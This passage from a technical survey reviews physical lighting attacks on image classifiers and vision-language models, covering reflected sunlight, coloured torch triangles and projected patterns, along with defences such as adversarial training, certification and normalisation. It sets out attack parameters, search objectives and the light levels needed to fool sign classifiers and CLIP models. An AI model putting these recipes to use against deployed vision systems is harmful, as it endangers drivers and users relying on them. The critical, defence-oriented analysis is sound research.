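Projectors work poorly in daylight, so in *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) reflected sunlight onto the target with a mirror. They placed a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of the mirror to set the colour and shape of the beam.

Their program defines the shape by placing its corners on a circle. A triangle takes nine numbers: two for the circle's centre, one for its radius, one for opacity, three for colour and two for angles. The first angle sets two corners at opposite ends of a diameter and the second sets the third corner, so every triangle has a right angle. Further angles produce pentagons and hexagons. A particle swarm, the method used for shadows on road signs, searches for the numbers that most reduce the classifier's confidence.

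In digital tests on 1,000 photographs, triangles of simulated light fooled six ImageNet networks on 97% to 99.5% of images. But the program draws the light as translucent paint, with an opacity of up to 0.7. Dark blue paint darkens a white page, while a blue beam can only add light to it, so some of the digital shapes would be impossible to project.

Wang and colleagues also ran a random search under the same settings, using only white triangles. It fooled the networks on 81.5% of images on average, and the swarm search raised this to 95.1%, so most of the success came from trying many bright triangles and keeping one that worked. The control is fairer than in most lighting papers because the random search also had repeated attempts.

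For the physical test, the team printed six photographs and lit them with rectangles optimised for ResNet50, using seven coloured sheets and plain white light. They took 48 pictures of the prints per light source from two metres away. Sunlight fooled the network in 81.25% of the pictures and a torch in 87.5%.

The attack had exactly the same success rates on VGG16 and DenseNet121, although the team had not optimised the rectangles for them. In the digital tests, rectangles made for another network, ResNeXt50, transferred on only 43% to 60% of images. The complete transfer with real light suggests that a less specific effect caused some of the errors, perhaps glare on the paper or a colour cast over the whole picture. Shining the same beam at random positions on the prints would have tested this. The result shows that reflected sunlight can work, but six prints are too few to estimate how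 often. The team expects the attack to fail in fog and rain.

### A coloured triangle against vision-language models

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to vision-language models. The paper describes its attack as the first physical attack on such models, but it is at most the first to use light, because *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had already reported success rates above 80% with visible text placed in real scenes.

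The MSLA attack also searches over nine numbers: the centre and radius of a circle, three colour values and three free angles, which allow triangles of any shape. It fixes the opacity at 0.5 and limits the radius to a fifth of the image's shorter side, so the triangle can cover at most about 4% of a 640 by 480 pixel image.

The search minimises

log(p + c) − H, with H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

where p is the model's probability for the correct label, c is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and pₖ is the probability of label k. H is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels. A genetic algorithm starts from 50 random triangles, combines the numbers of the more harmful ones and makes small random changes. It continues for up to 200 generations, or about 10,000 images per photograph, and stops as soon as the model's top label is wrong.

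Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the attack's strength to this formula. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to 44% when the search minimised the probability, to 31% when it minimised the logarithm of the probability, and to 29% when the entropy was added. But the algorithm chooses as parents the candidates with lower values, and taking a logarithm never changes their order. The first two searches should therefore have performed alike, so the 13-point gap between them probably comes from chance or from some other difference between the runs.

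The digital test used the same 300 photographs and 80 labels as ITA, the attack that repaints a scene under three lights. These are the percentages that each model labelled correctly:

| Model | Original | Triangle of shade | ITA | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/16 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP L/14 | 98 | 82 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 98 | 95 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 93 | 79 | 51 | 11 |

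A small coloured triangle misled the models more than relighting the whole scene did, perhaps because it acts like a sticker. The published errors support this explanation. Meta-CLIP labelled a bed "kite", and a heat map showed that the regions influencing the label had moved from the bed to the wall behind it. In other examples, models described a swan as a kite and a tyre as a pink umbrella. A bright triangle resembles a kite, so the models may have partly recognised the added shape rather than misread the object under new light.

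The team then gave pictures optimised against the CLIP encoders to the same six answering models as in the ITA tests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The scores are percentages for original and attacked pictures:

| Answering model | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 / 56.2 | 68 / 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 / 56.3 | 64 / 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 / 41.7 | 45 / 3 |
| BLIP-2, OpenAI CLIP encoder | 75.1 / 53.9 | 63 / 6 |
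| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP encoder | 75.0 / 49.9 | 54 / 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 / 59.4 | 68 / 15 |

Scores of 3% and 6% on questions are surprisingly low. At least one of the questions has a yes-or-no answer ("Is the pizza sitting on wood?"), and a model that ignored the picture would get some of those right by guessing. Either the set contains few such questions or GPT-4 graded harshly. LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, loses more on captions than InstructBLIP, with about 4 billion, which doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that larger models describe attacked pictures better.

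### From the screen to a torch

Zhao's team made the light by holding a coloured plastic sheet and a triangular paper cut-out in front of a torch. They first recorded how the sheet's colour appeared on the target camera and started the search from that colour. They then optimised a triangle on frames of an ordinary video of the object, cut out the shape using a protractor, projected it and filmed the object again. They shot each video for five to seven seconds with the phone on a tripod.

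In the published examples, the light made models describe a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", a backpack as a vase and a computer mouse as a remote control. The team selected these frames because the answers were wrong. For labelling, the team reports the share of misread frames for individual examples, but no average over all objects. The frames are also nearly identical and come from a fixed camera, so they give little evidence of what would happen if the camera moved.

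The models ranked differently in the digital and physical tests. OpenAI's CLIP lost the most accuracy on the digital pictures, but Zhao and colleagues list it among the models that the torch fooled less often. EVA-CLIP lost the least accuracy digitally but was among the easier models to fool physically. The digital scores therefore don't reliably predict which model a real beam will fool, perhaps because the program again draws light as translucent paint.

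The paper reports no tests with random triangles or plain torchlight in either setting. These controls matter because random triangles reached 81.5% in Wang's test, and plain white light caused nearly all the damage in Nichols and Jasper's. Filming each object under the torch without the cut-out, and again with the triangle in a few arbitrary places, would have taken minutes. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that a visible patch of coloured light can disturb these models, but not that choosing the patch carefully matters.

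### Room light, exposure and distance

Light adds up, so an attacker's lamp competes with whatever light is already there. If the surroundings put an amount A on a surface and the lamp adds P, then

brightness of the lit patch / brightness of the unlit surface = 1 + P/A.

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) measured the consequences for patterned light by projecting coloured patterns onto a real stop sign. Their office projector could add about 800 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface). The third column is calculated from their light levels using the formula above, and the last two show the share of video frames in which a sign classifier missed the stop sign.

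| Room light (lux) | Camera's automatic exposure | Greatest contrast | GTSRB classifier | LISA classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 33 ms | 7.7 | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| 180 | 25 ms | 5.4 | 90.53% | 99.95% |
| 300 | 18 ms | 3.7 | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 | 12 ms | 2.8 | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 | 9 ms | 2.3 | 12.79% | 69.05% |

On a sunny day, at about 18,000 lux, the same projector would give a contrast of only 1.04. The outdoor test with a moving car took place shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux. The attack succeeded on every frame against the two sign classifiers and on more than 77% of frames against two object detectors.

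The same formula gives the light a torch needs to match Zhao's digital opacity of 0.5. Blending a grey wall of pixel value 0.4 equally with a colour value of 0.8 gives 0.6. Because image files store brightness on a curve, raising the pixel value from 0.4 to 0.6 takes about 2.4 times as much light, so the torch must add 1.4 times the existing light. That is roughly 700 lux in an office lit at 500 lux, but 25,000 lux in full sun. A mirror works better in sunlight because its beam gets brighter as the sun does. It can nearly double the light on a sunlit surface, and the contrast is much higher in the shade.

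A change of exposure multiplies the brightness of lit and unlit areas by the same factor, so it preserves a pattern's contrast until pixels reach pure white. Gnanasambandam's team computed a pattern for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800. It still worked from ISO 200 to 1600 but failed at 3200, where many pixels were saturated. Automatic exposure matters more for smooth light. If a lamp doubles the light evenly across a scene, the camera can halve the exposure and record almost the same picture. The camera can't undo a change in the light's direction this way, because one side of the object remains brighter than the other. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that also depends on exposure. Lamps flicker too fast for people to see, and a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row, turns the flicker into stripes.

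A projector's beam spreads and weakens with distance. Lovisotto and colleagues calculate that a $3,200 projector could deliver the necessary 800 lux from 7.5 metres, and a $44,379 one from 13 metres. The edges of a reflected sunbeam also soften with distance, as the edges of a shadow do.

When the camera moves back instead, a matte surface keeps its brightness but fills fewer pixels. Broad shading from a lamp at one side stays visible, while the details of a pattern merge. Gnanasambandam's stop-sign attack failed once the camera zoomed out far enough. Lovisotto's team built their patterns from a coarse grid of 25 by 25 cells and optimised them for signs of many sizes. In dim light, these patterns worked at distances from 1 to 12 metres.

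## Training and certifying models against lighting changes

Researchers can use a projector to test a defence as well as to carry out an attack. Liu and colleagues, the team that relit rendered objects, took 500 photographs of real oranges under different projected light patterns to see whether a network would recognise them better after training on a few badly lit renderings.

Liu's team trained a WideResNet, a convolutional classifier, mainly on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 categories. They trained it in three ways, five times each. The table shows the average share of the orange photographs that the networks labelled correctly.

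| Training pictures | Correct on real oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 rendered oranges under random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 rendered oranges under adversarial light | 65.8% |

All three versions scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so adding the renderings did not visibly reduce accuracy on it. The renderings made up only about 0.17% of the training set, but the program changed their lighting on every pass through the data. For random light, it moved each lighting coefficient up or down by as much as 0.5. For adversarial light, it followed the gradient for up to 30 steps of size 0.05 and stopped once the network misclassified the image. Early in training, a slight change in lighting was enough to cause an error, but later the search needed drastic changes or failed within its 30 steps.

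The rise from 40.4% to 65.8% is the best evidence here that searching for harmful light helps in training. Both versions trained on the same number of rendered oranges, and the test used a real camera. But the lights came from different ranges. If each step has length 0.05, the search ends at most 1.5 from the original light, while a random draw over 147 coefficients is typically about 3.5 away. Some random lights may have been too extreme to be much use in training, and a narrower random range might have closed part of the gap.

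The rise from 4.6% to 40.4% is harder to interpret, because the plain network saw no rendered oranges under any light. Part of the gain may come from seeing more oranges, or from seeing them alone on a plain grey background. Training a version on 100 renderings under the original light would have shown how much.

The test also contains only oranges, so a network that labeled every picture "orange" would score 100%. The CIFAR-100 result doesn't rule out a milder bias toward that label, since oranges are only one of its 100 categories. Photographs of apples and tennis balls under the same projector would have shown whether the network had learned to recognize objects under that light or had just become more likely to label any object "orange". The experiment took place in one laboratory, and Liu and colleagues call it preliminary.

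### Training on shadows and brightness curves

Adversarial training normally means attacking every training image again on each pass, as the model changes. Zhong and colleagues considered this too slow for their triangular shadows on road signs, so they added one random shadow to each training image instead, with random corners and a random darkening factor. They then repeated their search on the retrained classifiers at a darkening factor of 0.43:

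| Collection and training | Correct on unaltered signs | Attacks that failed | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, ordinary | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| LISA, random shadows | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
| GTSRB, random shadows | 98.91% | 25.57% | 465 |

The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered signs by less than 0.1 percentage points and makes a successful attack several times slower, which matters if the attacker can make only a few queries. But the attack still fools the LISA classifier on 59% of images and the GTSRB classifier on 74%, far too often for a car to rely on either. The team tested the retrained models only on simulated triangular shadows, the same kind used in training, so the results don't cover shadows with other shapes or real shadows with soft edges.

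A full search during training might protect the classifiers better, as it did for the oranges. It would need around a hundred extra classifier runs per image at the start, and several hundred once the model had become harder to fool. A compromise that needs less computation would be to draw ten random shadows for each image and train on the most harmful one.

Huang and colleagues report a smaller gain from training on their brightness curves. They fine-tuned ResNet50 on 12,000 images, 6,000 of them made with their ALA attack. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs with lightness corruptions, such as added brightness, rose from 58.93% to 62.01%. They don't report its accuracy on unaltered photographs before and after, so that may have fallen. They also don't report how often ALA fools the retrained network, or how accurate the network would have been if trained on random curves instead of searched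 ones.

### What a certificate proves

A model that withstands one attack may still fail under a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no lighting setting within a stated range changes the model's label for a given picture. Testing many settings can't prove this, because a classifier may be right with the brightness raised by 0.20 and by 0.21 but wrong somewhere in between. Testing at smaller intervals narrows these gaps but doesn't eliminate them.

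Brightness and contrast are the easiest lighting changes to certify. Every pixel value x becomes

x′ = a·x + b,

where a sets the contrast and b the brightness. A photograph may have 150,000 values, but the attacker controls only these two numbers.

A small linear classifier shows how the proof works. It gives the correct label when the margin w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + c is above zero. Take a picture with three pixels, x = (0.3, 0.5, 0.6), weights w = (−2, 1, 2) and c = −0.8. The weighted sum of the pixels is −0.6 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the label is correct. The weights themselves add up to 1. After the change, the margin is therefore

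1.1·a + 1·b − 0.8.

Let a range from 0.9 to 1.1 and b from −0.1 to 0.1. The margin is linear in both, so its lowest value lies at a corner of this range:

| | b = −0.1 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

All four values are positive, so no setting in the range can change the label. If a can go as low as 0.8, the value at the worst corner drops to −0.02 and the proof correctly fails, because that setting does fool the classifier.

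A method designed for pixel noise would have failed to certify the smaller range too. It would let the three pixels vary independently within 0.17 to 0.43, 0.35 to 0.65 and 0.44 to 0.76. The worst combination makes the first pixel bright and the other two dark, and gives a margin of −0.43. No single choice of a and b produces that picture, so no lighting change in the range could cause this error.

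### Certifying an existing network

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to neural networks with a tool called Semantify-NN, which adds a layer in front of the network. The layer takes brightness and contrast settings and outputs the altered pixels, clipped so that no value goes below black or above white. An existing verifier for noise attacks can then treat the two settings as the input and the photograph as fixed.

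Networks contain many nonlinear functions, so checking the corners of the range is no longer enough. The verifier encloses each function between two straight lines and computes the lowest margin that these lines allow. That value can be lower than the true minimum but never higher, so a positive value proves that the prediction stays the same across the range. The lines fit poorly over a wide range, so Mohapatra and colleagues split the range into smaller parts and certify each one. The computation required grows with the number of parts.

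Their most detailed lighting results cover a single setting that shifts lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table gives the average shift over 200 test images. The last column gives the smallest harmful shift that a grid search found, so the true limit lies between the last two columns.

| Network | Pixels treated separately | Extra layer | Extra layer and splitting | Harmful shift found |
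|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| GTSRB signs, fully connected | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| GTSRB signs, trained on lightness changes | 0.005 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 0.398 |

Splitting brings the largest lightness shift proven safe to within about 10% of the smallest shift known to be harmful. Training on lightness changes raises both shifts by about 9%, which suggests that it made the network itself more robust.

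However, the networks are small, and the CIFAR-10 networks are only 60–70% accurate even before the lighting changes. Mohapatra and colleagues also evaluated each image against a randomly chosen wrong label. If the averages only guarantee that the network won't predict that label, the shifts guaranteed not to produce any wrong label would be smaller. When they varied brightness and contrast together, they tested contrast changes of at most 5%.

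### Voting over random brightness

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) certified much larger networks in *TSS* by using a smoothed classifier. It changes a picture's brightness by many random amounts, runs an ordinary network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Suppose that the random amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The network gives the correct label on a share p of the copies and any one wrong label on at most a share q. If an attacker adds b to every pixel, the random amounts centre on b instead of zero. For a small b, the old and new bell curves overlap so much that the vote can't change. Li's proof guarantees the label as long as

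|b| < (τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share p of the bell curve lies. With τ = 0.3, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.38. If the vote is a narrow 0.6 to 0.4, it covers only 0.08.

Contrast changes complicate the proof. Li and colleagues write the combined change as eᵏ(x + b), where x is the image, k sets the contrast and b sets the brightness. If the attacker raises the contrast first, a random brightness change added afterwards is smaller relative to the image. The attack therefore narrows the spread of the random changes as well as shifting their centre, so the proof has to allow for a less certain vote.

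They tested 500 images from each collection and estimated the vote from 100,000 random copies per image. Each certificate therefore has a chance of error, which they set at 0.1%. "Proven" in the table means that the label is correct and the certificate covers the whole range. A brightness change of 40% can add or subtract 102 grey levels.

| Collection and range | Ordinary network, unaltered | Ordinary network, attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Smoothed, proven |
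|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast ±40% | 88.6% | 9.6% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 74.4% | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast ±40% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier for brightness must be at least 70.0% accurate on unaltered photographs, because its certificates cover the case of no change. The protection therefore lowers accuracy on them by at most 4.4 percentage points. Some of the benefit comes from training, since Li's team also trained the underlying networks on randomly altered pictures.

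In a control test on the ordinary network, random brightness changes alone lower ImageNet accuracy to 19.6%. The stronger attacks lower it to 18.4%, a difference of six photographs. The difference is small because the attacks have only one number to choose, so searching for the best value gains little over picking one at random.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues prove a certified accuracy of 97.6% for brightness and contrast changes of up to 50%. For Semantify-NN, they report at most 74% with the same brightness range and contrast changes of only 5%. Semantify-NN has the advantage of certifying the network as it stands, whereas smoothing certifies only the vote over many runs of the network, so a system has to repeat those runs for each picture to get the protection.

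Li's formula also doesn't clip pixel values at 1. When the brightness rises by 0.4, it turns a pixel of 0.8 into 1.2, while a camera would record 1 and lose the detail. The certificates therefore don't cover overexposure, which is among the most likely failures under a strong lamp.

### Why a moving lamp is harder to certify

Li's proof relies on the fact that two successive brightness and contrast changes are equivalent to a single change of the same kind. The proof also requires only the photograph. The effect of moving a lamp, however, depends on the shape of the scene, which one photograph doesn't determine. A certificate for lamp movement would have to assume a shape, and it would not guarantee anything about the real object if that assumption were wrong.

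For a matte object of known shape, certification against changes in smooth lighting is still possible in principle. Each pixel is a weighted sum of nine lighting coefficients, so the calculation for the linear classifier extends from two numbers to nine. For a neural network, the number of proofs grows steeply with the number of lighting settings. Dividing each setting's range into ten parts requires 100 proofs for two settings and a billion for nine.

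A lamp's position adds another difficulty, because pixels don't change in proportion to it. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when their kind of verifier covers a set of pictures in one pass, it also covers every blend of them. In their example, averaging two pictures of a handwritten 3 at different angles produces something that looks like an 8. If pixel values are proportional to light, averaging a picture of a scene lit from the left with one lit from the right shows the scene under two lamps at half strength, with two faint shadows. A single lamp could never produce that picture, but the proof fails if the network misclassifies it. The remedy is again to split the range into small movements.

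Cast shadows make those movements very small. For changes such as rotation, where two in a row don't exactly equal a single change of the same kind, Li and colleagues test a series of positions and prove that the picture changes too little between them to alter the label. This is hard even for rotation, and their proven accuracy on ImageNet is 30.4% for angles of up to 30 degrees.

The same method gives a rough estimate for a shadow. Suppose a straight shadow edge crosses a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and lowers the values behind it from 0.8 to 0.4. When the edge moves by one pixel, 672 values (224 pixels in three colours) change by 0.4 each. The total change, the square root of the summed squares, is 10.4. If the smoothing adds pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies get the correct label, Li's formula gives a tolerated change of about 1.16. The test positions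 must then be less than a quarter of a pixel apart, so a sweep across the picture needs about 1,000 of them. With up to 10,000 noisy copies at each position, one photograph and one direction of movement take up to about 10 million runs of the network. Covering a lamp that could also move up and down might take a thousand times as many runs.

### Removing the light before recognition

Another defence is light normalisation, which processes each picture so that different lighting gives the same result. For brightness and contrast, the method is simple and exact. The program subtracts the picture's average value and divides by its standard deviation. If x′ = a·x + b with a above zero, the average becomes a times the old average plus b, and the standard deviation becomes a times the old one. Both settings then cancel:

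(x′ − new average) / new standard deviation = (x − old average) / old standard deviation.

After normalisation, the earlier example's three pixels, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, become −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07 under every setting of a and b that avoids clipping. Any classifier that receives these values therefore gives the same label throughout, with no vote and no limit on the range. The brightness certificates are therefore most useful for combinations that normalisation can't cancel, such as brightness and contrast with blur and a small shift of the picture, for which Li and colleagues prove 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

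Normalisation can't undo a change in the light's direction. When the lamp moves from one facet of the folded card to the other, the normalised values change from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. Local versions of the method subtract a blurred copy of the image, usually after taking logarithms so that the product of albedo and shading becomes a sum. This removes gradual shading but leaves the edges of cast shadows. It also removes broad differences in albedo that a classifier may need.

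A neural network trained to remove shadows can handle sharper edges, but it gives the attacker a second target. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) describes an attack on such networks that adjusts its noise budget to each pixel's brightness, so that the noise stays hard to see inside the shadow. Its developers used the attack to build the first benchmark of how well shadow-removal networks resist attack. A shadow remover can also fail without being attacked itself, as with the bright stripes that misled lane detectors.

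### Relit photographs as training data

The training experiments above used rendered oranges, flat triangles and brightness curves. A diffusion model such as IC-Light could supply more varied examples by relighting the ordinary photographs in a training set, without a 3D model of each object.

Relighting is slow, so training with random lights is more practical than searching for lights that mislead the model. The attack that placed three lights in a photograph took about 40 minutes to produce up to 4,000 relit images, or at least 0.6 seconds per image. At that speed, one graphics card could relight each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs once in about nine days. A full search for every photograph would take about 97 years, and adversarial training would have to repeat the search as the network changed.

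The labels need checking as well. Each relit copy keeps the original's label, but IC-Light sometimes alters details, and strong shadows can hide the object. Training on such copies would teach the network to answer confidently about things the picture no longer shows. People would have to label at least a sample, because discarding every copy that the current classifier gets wrong would also remove the difficult lighting that the training is meant to cover.

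A fair test would train one network on the original photographs, a second on copies from a neutral pass through IC-Light, and a third on copies under new light, then compare all three on photographs taken under real lamps. Only the third network's lead over the second would be due to the new light.

The test should also include tasks that depend on colour, because training under strongly tinted lights could make a network ignore colour, as with the robot arms. A sign classifier trained that way might read the numbers on signs correctly in any light but miss the red border that distinguishes one type of sign from another.

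## How lighting attacks compare with additive noise

Most defences for vision models assume that the attacker adds noise. Whether they also help against lighting attacks depends on how similar the two kinds of attack are. They differ most in how many parameters the attacker controls and how much the pixel values change, and these differences explain much of how the attacks perform.

### How many numbers the attacker controls

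A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a noise attack can choose each one separately. Lighting attacks search over far fewer parameters. The last column of the table divides 150,528 by the number of parameters, which gives the average number of pixel values per parameter.

| Attack | What the attacker sets | Numbers searched | Pixel values per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylight on a rendered object | Two angles for the sun, and turbidity | 3 | 50,176 |
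| Triangle of shade on a road sign | Coordinates of three corners | 6 | 25,088 |
| Relit face | Nine lighting coefficients | 9 | 16,725 |
| ITA | Position, intensity and radius of three lights | 12 | 12,544 |
| ALA | Slopes of a 64-piece brightness curve | 64 | 2,352 |
| Free light on a rendered object | 49 coefficients for each of three colours | 147 | 1,024 |
| Additive noise | Every pixel value | 150,528 | 1 |

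The figure of 147 overstates the attacker's freedom, because about 27 of those coefficients do nearly all the work on a matte surface.

A small change to a lighting coefficient adds that coefficient's fixed pattern of lighter and darker pixels to the image. The attacker can only mix these patterns in different amounts. On a smooth matte surface under soft light, every pattern varies gradually, so no mixture can produce speckle. This restriction also protects the model, which fails only if one of the possible mixtures changes its answer.

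A model's gradient is a vector in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and nine lighting patterns span only nine dimensions of that space. If the gradient has no special relation to those patterns, an attacker limited to them can use about √(9/150,528), or 0.8%, of its length. By this rough calculation, the change in lighting must be about 130 times as large as additive noise to raise the model's error by the same amount. If noise of one grey level per pixel fools a model, relighting would need about 130 grey levels, half the full range. The factor is 32 when 147 numbers describe the lighting and 224 when three do.

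The calculation assumes that the model's error grows in proportion to the change, which is unreliable for changes this large. Still, it fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who relit rendered objects and had more difficulty finding adversarial skies than adversarial lights with free coefficients. It also explains why a lighting attack usually needs changes so large that noise of the same size would be obvious.

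### Pixel changes of 0.03 and 0.82

Additive noise attacks are commonly limited to changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the relit images that Liu and colleagues showed beside noisy ones, the largest pixel change was about 0.82, or 209 grey levels. The objects still looked fairly natural, even though this change was about 26 times the noise limit.

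The side-by-side pictures somewhat exaggerate how much worse noise looks, because the two attacks share only a limit on the largest change. Noise with a limit of 0.82 can push almost every value to black or white, while a relit object may change by 0.82 in a few places and much less elsewhere. Matching the average change as well would be fairer, though noise would probably still look worse because people are used to seeing light vary.

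Ordinary changes of light can exceed the noise budget of 8 grey levels. Editing a photograph to be 20% brighter raises a pixel of value 0.5 to 0.6, a change of about 25 grey levels. Only pixels darker than about 0.16 stay within the budget. A photograph with a white shirt of value 0.8 could brighten by no more than 4%. Increasing the light itself by 20% has a smaller effect, because image files store brightness on a curve, but it still raises the mid-grey pixel by about 11 levels. On the folded card, the lamp can move only about 2.6 degrees before one facet exceeds the budget.

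A proof that a model withstands all noise of up to 8 grey levels therefore covers almost no changes of light. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) has definitions that make this precise. A threat model assigns to each input x a set N(x) of permitted versions, which always includes x itself. The model's adversarial risk is

average over inputs of [the largest loss on any x′ in N(x)].

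An adversary is "unforeseen" if it can alter an image in every way the defender prepared for and in other ways too. If a camera may face both noise and harmful lighting, its worst-case loss is at least as large as it would be under noise alone. The risk under noise is therefore a lower bound on the total risk but not an upper bound, so a model with a perfect noise certificate could still fail whenever the lighting changes.

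### Noise and light against the same models

Few of the studies in the earlier sections compare lighting attacks directly with additive noise, and the result depends on how each study limits the changes. Zeng's team set the same cap on pixel change for both attacks, and noise was far more effective. This mainly shows that noise achieves more for a given amount of pixel change.

The face-swapping experiments by Lyu's team made a fairer comparison, because neither attack had access to the target program. Relighting alone succeeded on 53.6% of images, between the 44.4% for noise limited to 2% of the pixel range and the 62.8% for noise limited to 5%. If success rises linearly between those limits, noise at the common budget of 8 grey levels (3.1% of the range) would succeed on about 51%, nearly the same as relighting.

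Combining the weaker noise with relighting raised the success rate to 79.6%. If the two attacks worked independently, the expected rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.444)(1 − 0.536), or 74%. The actual rate was slightly higher, so the images that resisted noise were generally not the ones that resisted relighting. A defence that stopped only one of the attacks would leave many images vulnerable to the other.

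The captioning experiments in *Light as Deception* included no attack that used noise alone. The closest was Jadena, which combines noise with a change of exposure. On the Flickr30K photographs, the CIDEr caption score of the BLIP model fell from 0.674 to 0.611 under ALA's brightness curve, 0.435 under Jadena and 0.190 under LightD. The attacks ranked in the same order on the other two captioning models. LightD's larger effect may come more from its light map's ability to vary freely at each pixel than from its use of light.

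### What the face study left out

Zhang and colleagues left noise attacks out of their tests on face matchers. They considered the comparison unfair because noise can adjust each pixel independently, so they used random relighting as the baseline instead.

Random relighting is the right control for measuring how much the search adds, but it doesn't replace a comparison with noise. That comparison would measure, among other things, the effect of the difference in how freely the two attacks can change an image. The team could have made it fairer by matching the attacks on how often people notice them. Without it, we can't tell whether the attack damages FaceNet more or less than barely visible noise would.

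The omission matters most for transfer between models, where extra freedom is less of an advantage because an attacker can use it to exploit quirks of a single model. Zhang's one-step network, trained only to mislead FaceNet, lowered FaceNet's AUC on CelebA by 0.033. It lowered the AUCs of ArcFace and CosFace by about 0.09, nearly three times as much, which is unusual for models an attack never used.

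Redrawing the face with a neural network is unlikely to be the main cause, because the random lights also went through a similar relighting network and, at the smallest budget, lowered ArcFace's AUC by only 0.0015. The general fragility of ArcFace and CosFace is a more likely cause. A noise attack made on FaceNet would show whether that fragility extends beyond lighting. If the noise also harmed ArcFace more than FaceNet, ArcFace was probably fragile to any disturbance in this test.

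### Does training against noise help against light?

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019; not the *OODFace* team) reports one of the broadest tests of whether protection against one attack carries over to others. The researchers trained 48 models against eight attacks, using 100 ImageNet categories. They then measured how well the models trained against noise withstood six attacks they had not been trained on: noise concentrated in fewer pixels, elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression values, fog, snow and a striped texture.

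They tested each attack at six strengths and calculated the score

100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training on that attack).

A model scores 100 if it does as well as the best models trained for that specific attack. In the table, "per pixel" means that no value could change by more than the stated number of grey levels during training. "Overall" means that the limit applied to the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. An overall limit of 2,400 corresponds to about 6 grey levels per value.

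| Noise used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against per-pixel noise | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per pixel, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per pixel, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Per pixel, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Overall, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Noise training helps against many unfamiliar attacks, but raising the per-pixel limit from 4 to 32 made the models better against noise and worse on average against everything else. Testing only with noise would have made the model trained with a limit of 32 look safest. Training on both kinds of noise together raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice as much computation.

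None of the six attacks changes the light source. Fog comes closest to a lighting change because it makes large areas paler and reduces contrast. Training on noise with the overall limit substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog. Networks can learn to handle this fog, since the best fog-trained model still labelled 64.7% of images correctly at the greatest strength. A likely reason noise training didn't help as much is that it trains networks to ignore small, independent changes, while fog changes neighbouring pixels together and by large amounts.

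Fog is still an imperfect substitute for light because it hides parts of the scene, which a new lamp may not do. Random versions of the team's new attacks also had little effect on classifiers, whereas random light caused about half the damage in most of the ITA tests. The fog result is therefore a reason to doubt that noise training protects against lighting changes, but it doesn't measure that protection.

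The same paper gives a hint about whether training on lighting changes protects against noise. AugMix is a training method that applies random mixtures of simple edits to each image, such as remapping tones or rotating and shifting the picture, but never adds noise. It gave a ResNet-50 some protection against fog, raising its score from 15.8 to 28.6 (from 12% to 21% average accuracy). It gave almost none against optimised per-pixel noise, where the score rose from 2.7 to 6.1 (from about 2% to 4% accuracy). Training on harmful light would probably do no better against noise, because smooth images expose a network to little speckle.

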